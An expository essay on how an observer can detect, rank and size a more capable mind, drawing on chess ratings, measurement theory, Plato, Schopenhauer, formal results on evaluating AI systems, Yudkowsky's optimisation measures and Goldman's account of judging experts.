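# How an observer can recognise a mind more capable than its own

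## What it would mean to recognise a more capable mind

Whether one mind can recognise another as more capable than itself is a question in the theory of knowledge, psychology and the testing of computer programs. It comes up whenever someone has to rely on a person or machine that can do what they cannot. Patients choose surgeons without knowing surgery, and engineers now evaluate AI systems that solve problems the engineers could not. The *observer* is the person, group or program that forms the judgement, and the *target* is the person or system being judged. The judgement is difficult because the observer seems to lack the ability it would need to check the target's work.

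### Detecting, ranking and sizing

A chess club member rated 1600 plays ten games against each of two visitors, Ruth and Omar, and loses all twenty. He hasn't been told their ratings. Afterwards a friend asks him which visitor is better, and by how much.

He can answer neither question, but he can be close to certain that both visitors are stronger than he is. If two players are equally strong and no game ends in a draw, the chance that a particular one loses ten games in a row is 1 in 1,024. He can tell that they are stronger without understanding any of their moves, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

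Suppose that Ruth's rating is in fact 2400 and Omar's is 2800, a level that only a few elite grandmasters reach. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, publishes a table that converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For any difference above 735 points, the expected score is 1.0 for the stronger player and .00 for the weaker. The club player is 800 points below Ruth and 1,200 below Omar, so he should expect to score zero against both. A second table converts scores into rating differences, but for a score of zero the difference is "necessarily indeterminate", and FIDE enters 800 only as a notional figure. The club player's results therefore do not show the large gap between Ruth and Omar, even though Omar should take about 92 per cent of the points if the two played each other.

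In practice, weak players do occasionally score against much stronger ones. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas on 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The stronger side scored 192 points, or 96.5 per cent. Such results are a poor guide to the distance between players, because in FIDE's table a score of 96.5 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 520 points, and every pair in Sonas's sample was more than 600 points apart. They are also rare. A club player's expected score is .02 against an opponent rated 600 points higher and .01 against one rated 700 points higher, so he would need more than a thousand decisive games against each to tell the two apart with any confidence.

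The friend's two questions are different from the one the twenty games answer. *Detecting* means telling that a target is more capable than oneself, *ranking* means putting two such targets in order, and *sizing* means saying how large a gap is. The club player can best rank Ruth and Omar by having them play each other. To size the gap between himself and Omar, he needs other players in between, each close enough to the next that the weaker one sometimes scores, so that he can add up the steps. Elo ratings, the system behind FIDE's tables, place club players and world champions on one scale in roughly this way. Adding up the steps assumes that a rating point means the same thing all along the scale, which Sonas's figures give some reason to doubt at the extremes.

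Theorists of measurement also distinguish scales that show only order from scales that also show distance. The standard example of the first kind, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. It runs from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. Equal steps on the Celsius scale do mean equal differences in temperature, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is arbitrary. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, in *Discourse on measurement* (2025), point out that people readily understand the claim that one woman is more extroverted than another, whereas "ten times more extroverted" has no meaning without a technical definition. The same is true of "ten times more intelligent". An observer therefore needs only order to detect or rank a more capable mind, but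 needs a unit to say how much more capable it is, and a true zero as well to say how many times more capable.

### Measured and observed properties

A *measured* property is one for which a fixed procedure gives the same number no matter who applies it. Length is measured in this sense, since anyone with a decent tape measure gets the same length for the same table. An *observed* property is one that people ascribe after watching how someone behaves, as when they call a colleague tactful. Two people can watch the same colleague and disagree about his tact without either having made a mistake in a procedure.

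Chess ability was first something players saw in one another, but it can be measured in a way quite close to how we measure length. Maul, Mari and Wilson (2018), in *Intersubjectivity of Measurement Across the Sciences*, imagine two people in different places whose chess ability is measured as 7 and 8. The second is the better player only if both numbers refer to the same scale. One way to ensure this is to keep a set of reference players ranked by strength and have each newcomer play them in order, from weakest to strongest, until he finds his place, much as a mineralogist places a stone by scratching it against reference minerals. Human reference players learn and change, so Maul and colleagues suggest storing their play in programs that anyone can use anywhere. This method only ranks players, and it gives the same result to any two newcomers who beat every reference player.

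Intelligence has had both treatments, sometimes from the same person. In 1904 the British psychologist Spearman published a study comparing children's intelligence with their ability to tell apart tones, shades and weights. He estimated intelligence in several ways. At a preparatory school he used the boys' examination rankings, both unadjusted and adjusted for age. At a village school in Berkshire he relied on the "general impression produced upon other people". Even if the teachers there said they could not rank a whole class, they could always name the brightest pupil, then the brightest of the rest, and so on to the end. For "common sense" he questioned the oldest child about her schoolmates, and arranged for the second oldest to arrive just as she left, so that neither knew beforehand what he wanted. All these methods produce a ranking, but only the examinations have a procedure that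 a stranger to the children could apply.

Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), defined measurable intelligence as "what the tests test". He observed that people differ widely in their scores, that they cannot change those scores much by trying harder, and that a second test puts them in nearly the same order as the first. He granted that the definition was narrow, and he thought psychologists would have done better to choose a technical term, since the everyday word covers much more. A year earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann had argued in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because the results are figures, readers easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler. Unlike intelligence, he argued, length is a quality that people have learned to isolate, in soldiers and bricks alike.

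Much of the difficulty comes from the word "intelligence", which people used to describe conduct long before anyone had a test for it. Linn (1989) calls intelligence "both a scientific and a folk concept" and attributes a good deal of confusion to these two uses. Two people who disagree about whether an observer can recognise superior intelligence may mean different things by it, one a test score and the other an impression of someone's conduct. More fundamentally, measurement theorists still dispute whether psychological attributes can be measured at all.

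### What "more capable" means

We can define *more capable* without settling that dispute. One mind is more capable than another, over a stated range of tasks, if it more often reaches correct answers or the goals it has chosen.

The definition here resembles Goldman's (2001) philosophical account of expertise in *Experts*. For Goldman, an expert in a field holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the great majority of people do, and can also work out true answers to new questions. Goldman adds a minimum standard, because someone slightly less misinformed than a thoroughly misinformed public is still not an expert. "More capable" is purely a comparison and has no such minimum. Goldman also sets aside people whose expertise lies in doing things well, such as violinists and billiards players. The definition here includes them, along with chess players, because it mentions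 goals.

"More often" means that a more capable mind can still fail sometimes. The players in Sonas's sample who lost seven points to much weaker opponents were still the stronger players, and one correct answer from an observer does not show that the target is no better. The word *chosen* matters because a grandmaster who lets a child win has achieved his goal, so his defeat is not evidence of how well he plays.

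Whether one mind is more capable than another depends mostly on the range of tasks, which people leave out. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), Lippmann imagined a committee told to devise a test, no more than an hour long, of the true athletic capacity of all men for the whole of their careers. Part of the absurdity is that a sprinter and a golfer are good at different things. A chess champion may likewise know less medicine than a nurse, so an observer who detects superiority in one field cannot assume it in another. The range should also specify the time allowed. FIDE rates a game involving a player of Ruth's strength only if each side has at least 120 minutes to think, and the ranking of players at that pace could change if each side had one minute. Boring answered the complaint that intelligence tests are unfair to people who work slowly but accurately by saying that such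 people do get there, only later than their rivals. Whether this makes them less capable depends on whether the task has a deadline.

Success can come from knowledge, skill or general intelligence. Knowledge is a stock of true information, and skill is the ability to carry out a particular kind of performance. General intelligence is harder to define. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Science News' *Essence of g* explains that Spearman used this pattern to derive a single general factor, *g*, which he took to reflect a person's facility for reasoning about mental tasks of every kind. Boring compared intelligence to power in the physicist's sense, and each special ability to a machine that uses the power. He gave the example of army surgeons who rated low on mental tests but whose value to the army nobody doubted, because they had the knowledge and skill that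 surgery requires. Not every psychologist separates the three. Humphreys (1994) defines intelligence as the whole acquired repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge, which makes the surgeons' training part of their intelligence.

The source of a target's success doesn't affect whether it is more capable at surgery, because the definition only counts successes. But the source matters a great deal when an observer wants to predict how the target will do on tasks the observer hasn't seen. If the target succeeds because it has memorised a field, the observer has little reason to expect the same success in another. If it succeeds because of something many abilities share, the observer has some reason, which is stronger the more closely performance in the two fields is correlated.

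### Ground truth, answer keys and ceilings

An observer that scores particular answers, moves or performances is a *judge*, and it needs something to score them against. The *ground truth* is the correct answer or the real outcome, whether or not the observer knows it. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people alive in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was right, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe on that date in 2130 will be able to check it by looking up.

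A test usually measures agreement with an *answer key*, the record of accepted answers, rather than with the ground truth itself, and the people who write the key can be wrong. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* describes a question from the 1982 SAT, the American college admissions test, that asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle three times its radius. The answer key gave three, but the correct answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels round a path whose radius is four times its own. Four was not among the options, so marking by the key would have counted against the students who understood the question best. Of the 300,000 students who took the test, three reported the mistake, and every exam then needed a new score.

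The *ceiling* of a test or a judge is the level of ability above which it can no longer tell targets apart. Spearman met this limit when he adjusted the preparatory school's examination order for age. The top boy could not rank higher than first, however able he was, so Spearman credited him with five extra places, and the next four boys with four, three, two and one. He based the five on the average spread of ranks in the school, so it was a reasonable guess about top boys in general but contained no information about this one. FIDE's notional 800 points are a similar guess. The club player was also a test with a ceiling, and Ruth and Omar were both above it.

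### Five answers

There are five main views on whether an observer can recognise a more capable mind, and from what evidence. The first is that only an equal can judge. This worry goes back to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The second is that results reveal ability, so an observer who can see who wins, or whose predictions come true, need not understand how. The third is that checking an answer is easier than finding it, which would let a weaker mind verify work it could never have produced. The fourth is that a well-made set of tasks can measure ability even when the people who give the test would do badly on it. The fifth, suggested by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1948, is that intelligence lies partly in the observer, so whether a mind seems intelligent depends on both the mind and the observer.

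## The view that only an equal can judge

People consult doctors because they do not know medicine themselves. If judging a doctor requires medical knowledge, the people who most need a doctor are the least able to choose a good one, and only other doctors can choose well for them. Goldman traces this problem to Plato, and some philosophers still defend a version of the view that laypeople cannot judge experts. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements among experts.

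### The doctor and the impostor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), a dialogue about the virtue of temperance, Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. He thinks that whoever has it can examine other people and find out what they know and what they do not. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that there may be such a science, and asks what someone who had it could do with it.

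Socrates starts from the fact that each art has its own subject. People know health through medicine and harmony through music. Someone who had only the science of science could recognise that another person knew something, but not what it was, so they could not tell a doctor from a man pretending to be one.

Socrates then asks how the temperate man would test a supposed doctor. Sciences differ by their subjects, so he would have to examine the man on cases of health and disease, and ask whether his words about them are "truly spoken" and his acts "rightly done". Critias agrees that nobody could judge either without knowing medicine. The temperate man would therefore have to be a doctor too. Otherwise, Socrates concludes, "one will only distinguish one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

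Socrates describes a state whose rulers can tell who knows what. They hand each task to someone who knows how to do it, and everyone lives without error. If his argument is right, no ruler has the knowledge this would require.

Plato's argument rests on two premises. The first is that testing a doctor means checking whether what he says and does is correct, not going by his manner or reputation. This is reasonable if the observer wants knowledge and not just a decent guess. The second is that nobody can check what a doctor says and does without knowing medicine, and most of the later dispute is about this premise. The argument concludes only that the judge must share the doctor's art. A mediocre doctor shares it with a brilliant one, so the argument leaves open whether a lesser craftsman can recognise a greater one.

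### Seeing over one's own height

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer denied that an observer can recognise a mind more capable than his own. His *Counsels and Maxims* says that "No man can see over his own height," meaning that we can see in another person only as much as we have in ourselves. In his view, an observer of very low intelligence who meets a great mind will notice only the weaknesses in its owner's character, and the higher qualities will be as invisible to him as colours are to a blind person.

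Schopenhauer adds that a superior mind shows less of itself in such company, because qualities that only one person in a conversation has cannot come into play, and the talk sinks to the lower level. He expects confident mistakes as a result. He predicts that if a large group of clever people contains two blockheads, the two will be drawn together, and each will secretly rejoice at having found at least one intelligent person in the room. The psychologists Kruger and Dunning later tested a related idea by experiment, but Schopenhauer offers only his own observation of society.

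He also treats two claims of different strength as one. "Intellect is invisible to the man who has none" and the comparison with colours are about people who lack an ability altogether. The remark about height is about people who have less of it, which is more common. A weak chess player, for example, may well see the point of a strong player's sacrifice two moves later, when he has lost his queen.

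Even Schopenhauer's comparison with colours proves less than he wants, because a blind woman knows that other people can see. They tell her who is standing silently across the room, and she can confirm it when that person speaks. This gives her ample evidence that they have a sense she lacks, though she does not know what seeing is like and might have trouble saying which of two friends has the better eyesight.

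The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans explain more carefully when judgement works in only one direction. Their book *Rethinking Expertise* classifies the ways people judge experts, and *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, sets out the scheme. Judgements that rest on a substantive understanding of the subject are "down-directional", meaning that they run from people who know more to people who know less. Collins and Evans call one form of this *downward discrimination*. On this account, a junior physicist who assesses a senior one by going through her physics is judging in the wrong direction, even though they work in the same field.

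This view is based on how people become experts. According to *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), a paper by Collins and Martin Weinel, expertise in a technical field includes tacit knowledge, which as far as anyone knows people acquire only through sustained contact with those who have it. Outsiders who only read the literature do not pick up the specialists' sense of what to take seriously.

Collins and Evans allow two exceptions that weaken the claim that only an equal can judge. First, an architect can recommend a tiler's work without having laid a tile, because he has long experience of how people judge tiling. The judge therefore needs to match the target in judging the work, but need not be able to do it. Second, people can use social cues to judge experts, whether those experts know more or less than they do. Collins and Weinel give the example of the Moon landings. Hardly anyone can verify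 the technical record, but anyone can work out that the Soviet Union would have exposed a fake. That is good evidence that the landings happened, though it doesn't show how able the engineers were. According to *Expertise and public policy*, the Parliament of Australia's guide to using experts, such strategies are more reliable in combination, but none is free of problems.

### A formal version

Plato and Schopenhauer both assume that a judge cannot respond to a difference it does not perceive. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) turns this assumption into a mathematical theory, with the evaluation of AI systems in mind.

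An observer's *partition* divides all the inputs the observer might be shown into classes. Each input belongs to exactly one class, and two inputs share a class if and only if they look the same to the observer. One partition is *finer* than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates, and at least one more pair.

Mahran assumes that an observer's response to an input depends only on how the observer perceives it. If P(s) is what the observer perceives when shown the input s, then any verdict it reaches is some function g of P(s). If two inputs s and t are in the same class, P(s) = P(t), and so g(P(s)) = g(P(t)). The observer must therefore give both inputs the same verdict, however carefully it thinks.

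A small case, adapted from an example of Mahran's with twenty inputs, shows what follows. Clara marks worked solutions to mathematics problems, and she looks only at the last line. There are four solutions:

- *a* has sound working and ends in 3
- *b* has faulty working and ends in 3
- *c* has sound working and ends in 8
- *d* has faulty working and ends in 8

Clara's partition has two classes, {a, b} and {c, d}. She cannot mark *a* above *b*, because to her they are the same solution.

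Clara now tests three people. She hands each person the four solutions in turn, asks for a matching one back each time, and accepts what she gets if it looks to her just like the one she gave. Mahran calls this the *echo test*.

| Person | What the person can tell apart | Partition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | the last line only | {a, b}, {c, d} | passes |
| Dora | the last line and the working | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | passes |
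| Emil | the working, but not a 3 from an 8 | {a, c}, {b, d} | fails |

Emil fails because *a* and *c* look the same to him, so he gives the same reply to both. That reply ends in either 3 or 8, and Clara rejects it in one of the two cases. More generally, if any target cannot tell apart two inputs that its observer can, it must give both the same reply, and that reply cannot match both because they look different to the observer. A target that passes on every input must therefore tell apart every pair that the observer can, so it discerns at least as much as the observer does.

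The result sets no upper limit on the ability of whoever passes. Ben and Dora both pass, and Clara gets back two solutions ending in 3 and two ending in 8 from each of them. Ben separates four of the six possible pairs of solutions and Dora separates all six, but Clara cannot tell this from their replies.

Passing is consistent with a partition equal to hers and with any finer one. A finer mind could therefore pass as the observer's peer.

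Asking more questions of the same kind does not help, because the limit is Clara's own perception. Mahran proves that no test she could mark by her own perception reveals more about a target's discernment than the echo test does. He concludes that behaviour alone can establish that an AI system draws a distinction, but cannot establish that it lacks one unless the system cooperates.

Emil might pass by guessing. Suppose he returns a solution ending in 3 with probability p when he sees *a* or *c*. His chance of passing on both is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. If Clara presents each of the two solutions five times, the chance that he passes every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

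Emil's failure does not show that he discerns less than Clara overall, since he reads the working and she does not. Mahran expects such mixed cases, in which neither party is simply the other's superior, to be typical of agents that are built differently. Cooperation is worthwhile in these cases because Clara can tell a 3 from an 8 and Emil can tell sound working from faulty, so together they separate all four solutions. If they mark as a pair, Ben now fails and Dora can still pass. A group can recognise discernment that none of its members has alone, provided that the members see different things, so a second marker who also read only the last line would add nothing to Clara's marking.

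### Discernment without competence

A photocopier would pass Clara's test, even though it cannot do mathematics. It returns every solution exactly as it received it, so by Mahran's definition it separates all four. Mahran accepts this, and proves only that a target that cannot tell apart two questions with no correct answer in common will get at least one of them wrong. A target that can tell them apart may still get both wrong.

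This gap matters a great deal if "more capable" means reaching correct answers or chosen goals more often. The club player who lost twenty games to Ruth and Omar can copy any chess position onto paper without a mistake, so by Mahran's definition he separates every position from every other, just as Omar does. Omar wins because of what he works out from the position, and the theory does not model how hard that is. It therefore sets no limit on the club player's judgement of Omar's moves. If he cannot judge them, it is because he cannot calculate far enough. Mahran's proof fits Schopenhauer's comparison with colours, where the observer cannot perceive a difference at all, but does not establish the remark about height.

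The theory also idealises the observer. It guarantees a lower bound only if the observer tries every relevant pair of inputs, which is rarely feasible. It also treats two inputs as either distinguishable or not, whereas people often half-notice a difference. Mahran leaves open how far the results apply in such cases.

### When the patients recover

Socrates and Critias agree too quickly that nobody can check a doctor's acts without knowing medicine. Anyone can tell a living patient from a dead one. If a doctor says that one patient will be walking within a week and another will die within the month, his neighbours can wait and see whether he was right. The premise is therefore false as a universal claim, and Plato's conclusion does not follow where anyone can see the results.

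The neighbours may learn little from seeing who recovers, because many patients recover without help. Suppose that 90 per cent recover under a real doctor and 70 per cent under an impostor whose remedies do nothing. If the neighbours see ten patients of each, the impostor's patients will do at least as well as the doctor's about one time in five. Watching more patients makes this error less likely, but it does not correct for the doctor attracting the most serious cases. To allow for that, the neighbours would have to know which cases were most serious, which takes medical knowledge. Assigning patients by lot would avoid the problem, but patients seldom agree to this.

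Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes a similar point about car mechanics, whose customers can judge a repair by its results but may still be unable to judge the advice that led to it. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Asking friends how often their mechanics recommend new pads doesn't help much either, since the friends may drive differently.

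Levy argues more broadly against the hope, which he finds in Goldman, that novices can assess experts when they cannot assess the experts' claims. He argues that it takes expertise to interpret the signs of a good expert. For instance, agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they are suitably independent of one another. But scientists constantly have to rely on each other's work, and how much reliance is healthy varies by field, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a consensus is sound or whether experts are just following one another. In the hardest public disputes, researchers contest even the outcomes. They still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

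These are mostly problems of ranking. Levy's novice must decide which of two apparent experts to trust when they contradict each other. It is often clear that both know far more about the subject than the novice does. Levy also grants that a record of successful repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics. His argument is strongest where outcomes are slow, disputed or hard to attribute to anyone. In those cases it also counts against a novice's ability to detect expertise, because a skilled impostor can sound much like an expert.

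An observer who can see outcomes can detect a more capable mind without being its equal. The club player could tell from his twenty defeats alone, and an examiner who has secretly been given the answer key can mark answers he could not have worked out himself. The view that only an equal can judge is more plausible for ranking more capable minds or measuring how far ahead they are. The club player's defeats do not show whether Ruth or Omar is stronger, and he cannot find out by studying their moves.

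Letting only equals judge would not make the judgement reliable. Astrologers recognise one another as competent, much as doctors do, so an outsider who can consult only members of each group will hear from both that their own members are competent. The members may also be no better than outsiders at finding a mistake they all share. Mahran proves that if two things look the same to someone, that person cannot discover from separate encounters with them that they are different. If every doctor in a town confuses the same two diseases, they will all approve each other's diagnoses, and the first sign of the error may be that half the patients do not get better.

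## The view that results reveal ability

On the view that results reveal ability, an observer can recognise a more capable mind by what it achieves, without following its reasoning. Plato thought only another doctor could follow a doctor's reasoning, but people without medical training can notice that half the patients in a town are not getting better. The observer still has to know what the mind is trying to achieve and be able to tell whether it has done so.

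### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their play. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both in every position. His belief still has content, because he expects Kasparov to win a game between them, and a win for Mr. G would count against it.

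He compares this with being a passenger in a strange city while a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and made different turns. He only needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, knows the city and can plan a route.

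*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how observers who come to think another mind more capable become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the outcome. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a mind of amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's law* holds that you cannot predict exactly what someone smarter than you would do, because if you could, you would be that smart yourself.

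IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the history in *Chess and Informatics*. If the club player rated 1600 could predict every move Deep Blue would make, he could play those moves himself and be just as strong. He is not that strong, so his predictions must be wrong in some positions. He might still predict most of the moves in a game, because most are fairly obvious, and lose because of three he missed.

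Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play. At noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect opponent and understand every move the opponent makes. One reader objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict every move. This is true, but the person would then also be playing at Deep Blue's strength, though too slowly to finish calculating the first move within a tournament's time limit.

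The law does not work in reverse, since a target can be unpredictable without being more capable. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a program that searches among options people find hard to think about. Its choices may surprise everyone even though it is less competent overall than a person. Random moves are also hard to predict, so an observer who treated surprise as a sign of ability would overrate an opponent who made them.

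Arbital uses an imaginary chess opponent, RandomBlue, to separate surprise from ability. In each position, the observer writes down how likely he thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer's predictions for each move are therefore the same for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move he gave a 2 per cent chance, he supposes that the move has a strength he missed and becomes less hopeful of winning, whereas if RandomBlue plays it, he supposes that a bad move came up by chance.

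Strictly speaking, these expectations are inconsistent. If the observer could multiply out his probabilities over every possible game, he would get the same chance of winning against both opponents, but the calculation is so large that he never notices. He is still right to expect different results, because he knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, which his guesses about single moves do not capture. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of every bounce can work out that the ball will end at the bottom, but predicting that Kasparov will win requires knowing that he is trying to win, as well as the odds of each of his moves.

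Suppose the observer doesn't know which of the two he is playing. He can't tell from any single move, because he considers each move equally likely from either. But if he has lost by move thirty, he has good reason to think he was playing Deep Blue. An observer at this level can judge a strange move to be brilliant only if he already believes the player is strong, and he usually believes that because of earlier results.

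### How much a defeat reveals

Elo ratings take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. The usual formula for a player's expected score in one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Between equals D is zero and the expected score is one half. For the weaker player D is negative, and the expected score falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected points from 1,000 games |
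|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 200 | 240 |
| 400 | 91 |
| 800 | 9.9 |
| 1,200 | 1.0 |

The last two rows show the club player's expected scores against Ruth, rated 2400, and Omar, rated 2800. FIDE's table, which follows a slightly different curve, rounds both to zero. Once the gap is large, each further 400 points divides the weaker player's expected score by about ten, so further increases in the opponent's strength change the results less and less.

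This is why the club player's defeats could not show him which visitor was stronger. If we ignore draws, his chance of losing all ten games is about 91 per cent against Ruth and 99 per cent against Omar. Even if he lost 100 games in a row to a stranger who he thought was equally likely to be 800 or 1,200 points above him, the odds would favour the larger gap by only about 2.4 to 1.

The same formula shows how a chain of intermediate players recovers the size of the gap. Suppose that five players, rated 1800, 2000, 2200, 2400 and 2600, stand between the club player and Omar, and that each of the seven plays 100 games against the next one up. The weaker player in each match should score about 24 points. Turning the formula round gives the rating gap for a score s, expressed as a fraction of the points:

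gap = 400 × log₁₀((1 − s)/s)

For s = 0.24 this is 200 points, and the six steps add up to 1,200.

Adding the steps assumes that the odds of winning multiply along the chain. Ignoring draws, each player is about 3.16 times as likely to beat the player below as to lose. Over six steps, those odds multiply to about 1,000 to 1, which is also what the formula gives Omar against the club player. The assumption could fail if, for instance, one player in the chain had a style that troubled the next.

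If the chain holds, it makes good use of a limited number of games. A match of 100 games measures the gap between neighbours with a standard error of about 40 points. Errors in different matches partly cancel, so the total of 1,200 has a standard error of about 100. If the club player played all 600 games against Omar instead, he would more likely than not score nothing, which would be consistent with a gap of 1,200 points or 3,000.

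The method needs players at every level. If one player were rated 800 points above everyone else, the others would know he was the best, but they could estimate his lead only from the rare games he failed to win. Close matches are also poor evidence. Deep Blue's one-point win over Kasparov suggests that they were similar in strength, but six games are too few to show with much confidence which was stronger.

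### Achievements without an opponent

Most achievements do not come from a game with a winner and a loser. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a measure that needs no opponent. The observer lists every outcome that could have come about, and counts those that the target would have liked at least as well as the one it reached. *Optimisation power*, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of their share of the total:

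optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Nadia, a courier, has seven parcels to deliver and wants the shortest route. She can visit seven addresses in 5,040 different orders. Suppose only five of these, including her own, give a route at least as short as hers. The share is 5/5,040, or 1 in 1,008, so her optimisation power is about 10 bits. Each further bit would halve the share. An observer with a map and a computer can work this out without knowing how she planned the route. The figure also measures how surprising the result would be if nobody had planned it, since a random order would do this well about once in 1,008 attempts.

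One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of attempts. Someone who didn't know how to plan a route could measure 1,008 random orders, keep the shortest, and have a 63 per cent chance of matching Nadia. Another reader asked how the measure distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also allow people to reach unlikely goals. The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, contain a similar objection. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same result may take very different amounts of ability.

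The review's version of the measure replaces the count of outcomes with a *default distribution*, the probability of each outcome if the target does nothing or does something standard. Getting a taco in the desert then scores more bits, because it is less likely by default. But someone has to choose this distribution, and the reader who raised the taco example replied that working out which outcomes are likely by default is most of the original problem.

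These objections are serious if an observer wants to sum up everything a target has ever achieved in one number. They matter less for comparing two targets, because the observer can give both the same task, with the same resources and number of attempts. Chess roughly meets these conditions, which is one reason its results are such good evidence.

The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so Nadia would get the same number of bits whether her route was ten metres longer than the best one or ten kilometres longer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers versions that account for how much better one outcome is than another, and finds none of them satisfactory. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offers it as a standard that practical judgements approximate.

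### When the target's goal is unknown

Nadia's 10 bits depend on her wanting a short route. If she instead wanted to reach the bakery before it closed, the same order of stops might be the best or among the worst.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can make the mistake of choosing one after seeing the result, which lets them credit anything with enormous ability. Yudkowsky imagines 30 coin tosses that give some random-looking sequence. There are about a billion possible sequences, so if a mind wanted exactly this one, it has shown 30 bits of optimisation power. But the same would be true of any other sequence.

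Yudkowsky's answer is to guess the goal from part of the evidence and test the guess on results the observer hasn't yet seen. If a mind wants this sequence, the next 30 tosses should produce it again, which would happen by luck about once in a billion times. Even if they do, the explanation may not involve a goal. A coin that always lands heads doesn't want to land heads, and "it always lands heads" predicts its tosses just as well as supposing that it does. Supposing a goal helps when the steps change but the outcome doesn't. If the friend's usual road is closed and he takes another to the airport, an observer who knows he wants to get there can predict that he will arrive, but one who knows only his usual turns can't.

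*Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, considers a harder case, in which a traveller on another planet finds a machine and does not know what it is for. Its cables are made of a flexible superconductor and carry large currents, and dozens of gears mesh perfectly. Most shapes that turned against each other would jam or fly apart. The traveller can therefore recognise that something has solved the problems of transmitting force and carrying electricity, which are worth solving for many different final goals.

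Some of his readers pointed out that natural selection has also produced gears and electrical generators, with no mind involved. Another said that nobody can tell a made thing from a natural one without knowing a good deal about what its surroundings produce on their own. Both points seem right. The gears are evidence that some process selected for things that work, but the traveller needs to know about the planet before attributing them to a mind.

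Concluding that the makers are more capable than the traveller requires more evidence. The gears do not provide it, since any decent workshop on Earth can cut gears that mesh. The cables might, if they superconduct at temperatures where no human material does, because their makers would then have solved a problem that the traveller's own civilisation has tried and failed to solve.

In Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, the observer knows the goal but cannot understand the method. People in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand why someone might run river water over its surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would lack the physics that explains why it works, but they would notice the cold if someone switched one on.

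### Two experts who disagree

People often have to choose whom to believe before anyone can switch anything on. When two apparent experts contradict each other, a novice faces what Goldman calls the *novice/2-expert problem*. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or does not trust them enough to use them, and will not have time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

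1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. the agreement of other experts with one side
3. appraisals of the two by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
4. signs of interest or bias
5. the experts' track records

Novices can seldom assess an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. On bias, he cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference is a good reason to discount a company-sponsored study, but it is weak evidence of which researchers are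 more able.

Goldman treats agreement between experts more mathematically. Suppose an expert is right about yes-or-no questions 80 per cent of the time. If she asserts something that a novice had thought as likely as not, the novice should now give odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. If a second expert, equally reliable and independent of her, asserts it too, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman shows that they also stay there if the second expert endorses only 40 per cent of the first one's claims, provided that he is just as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one, and adding more followers like him would not change the odds.

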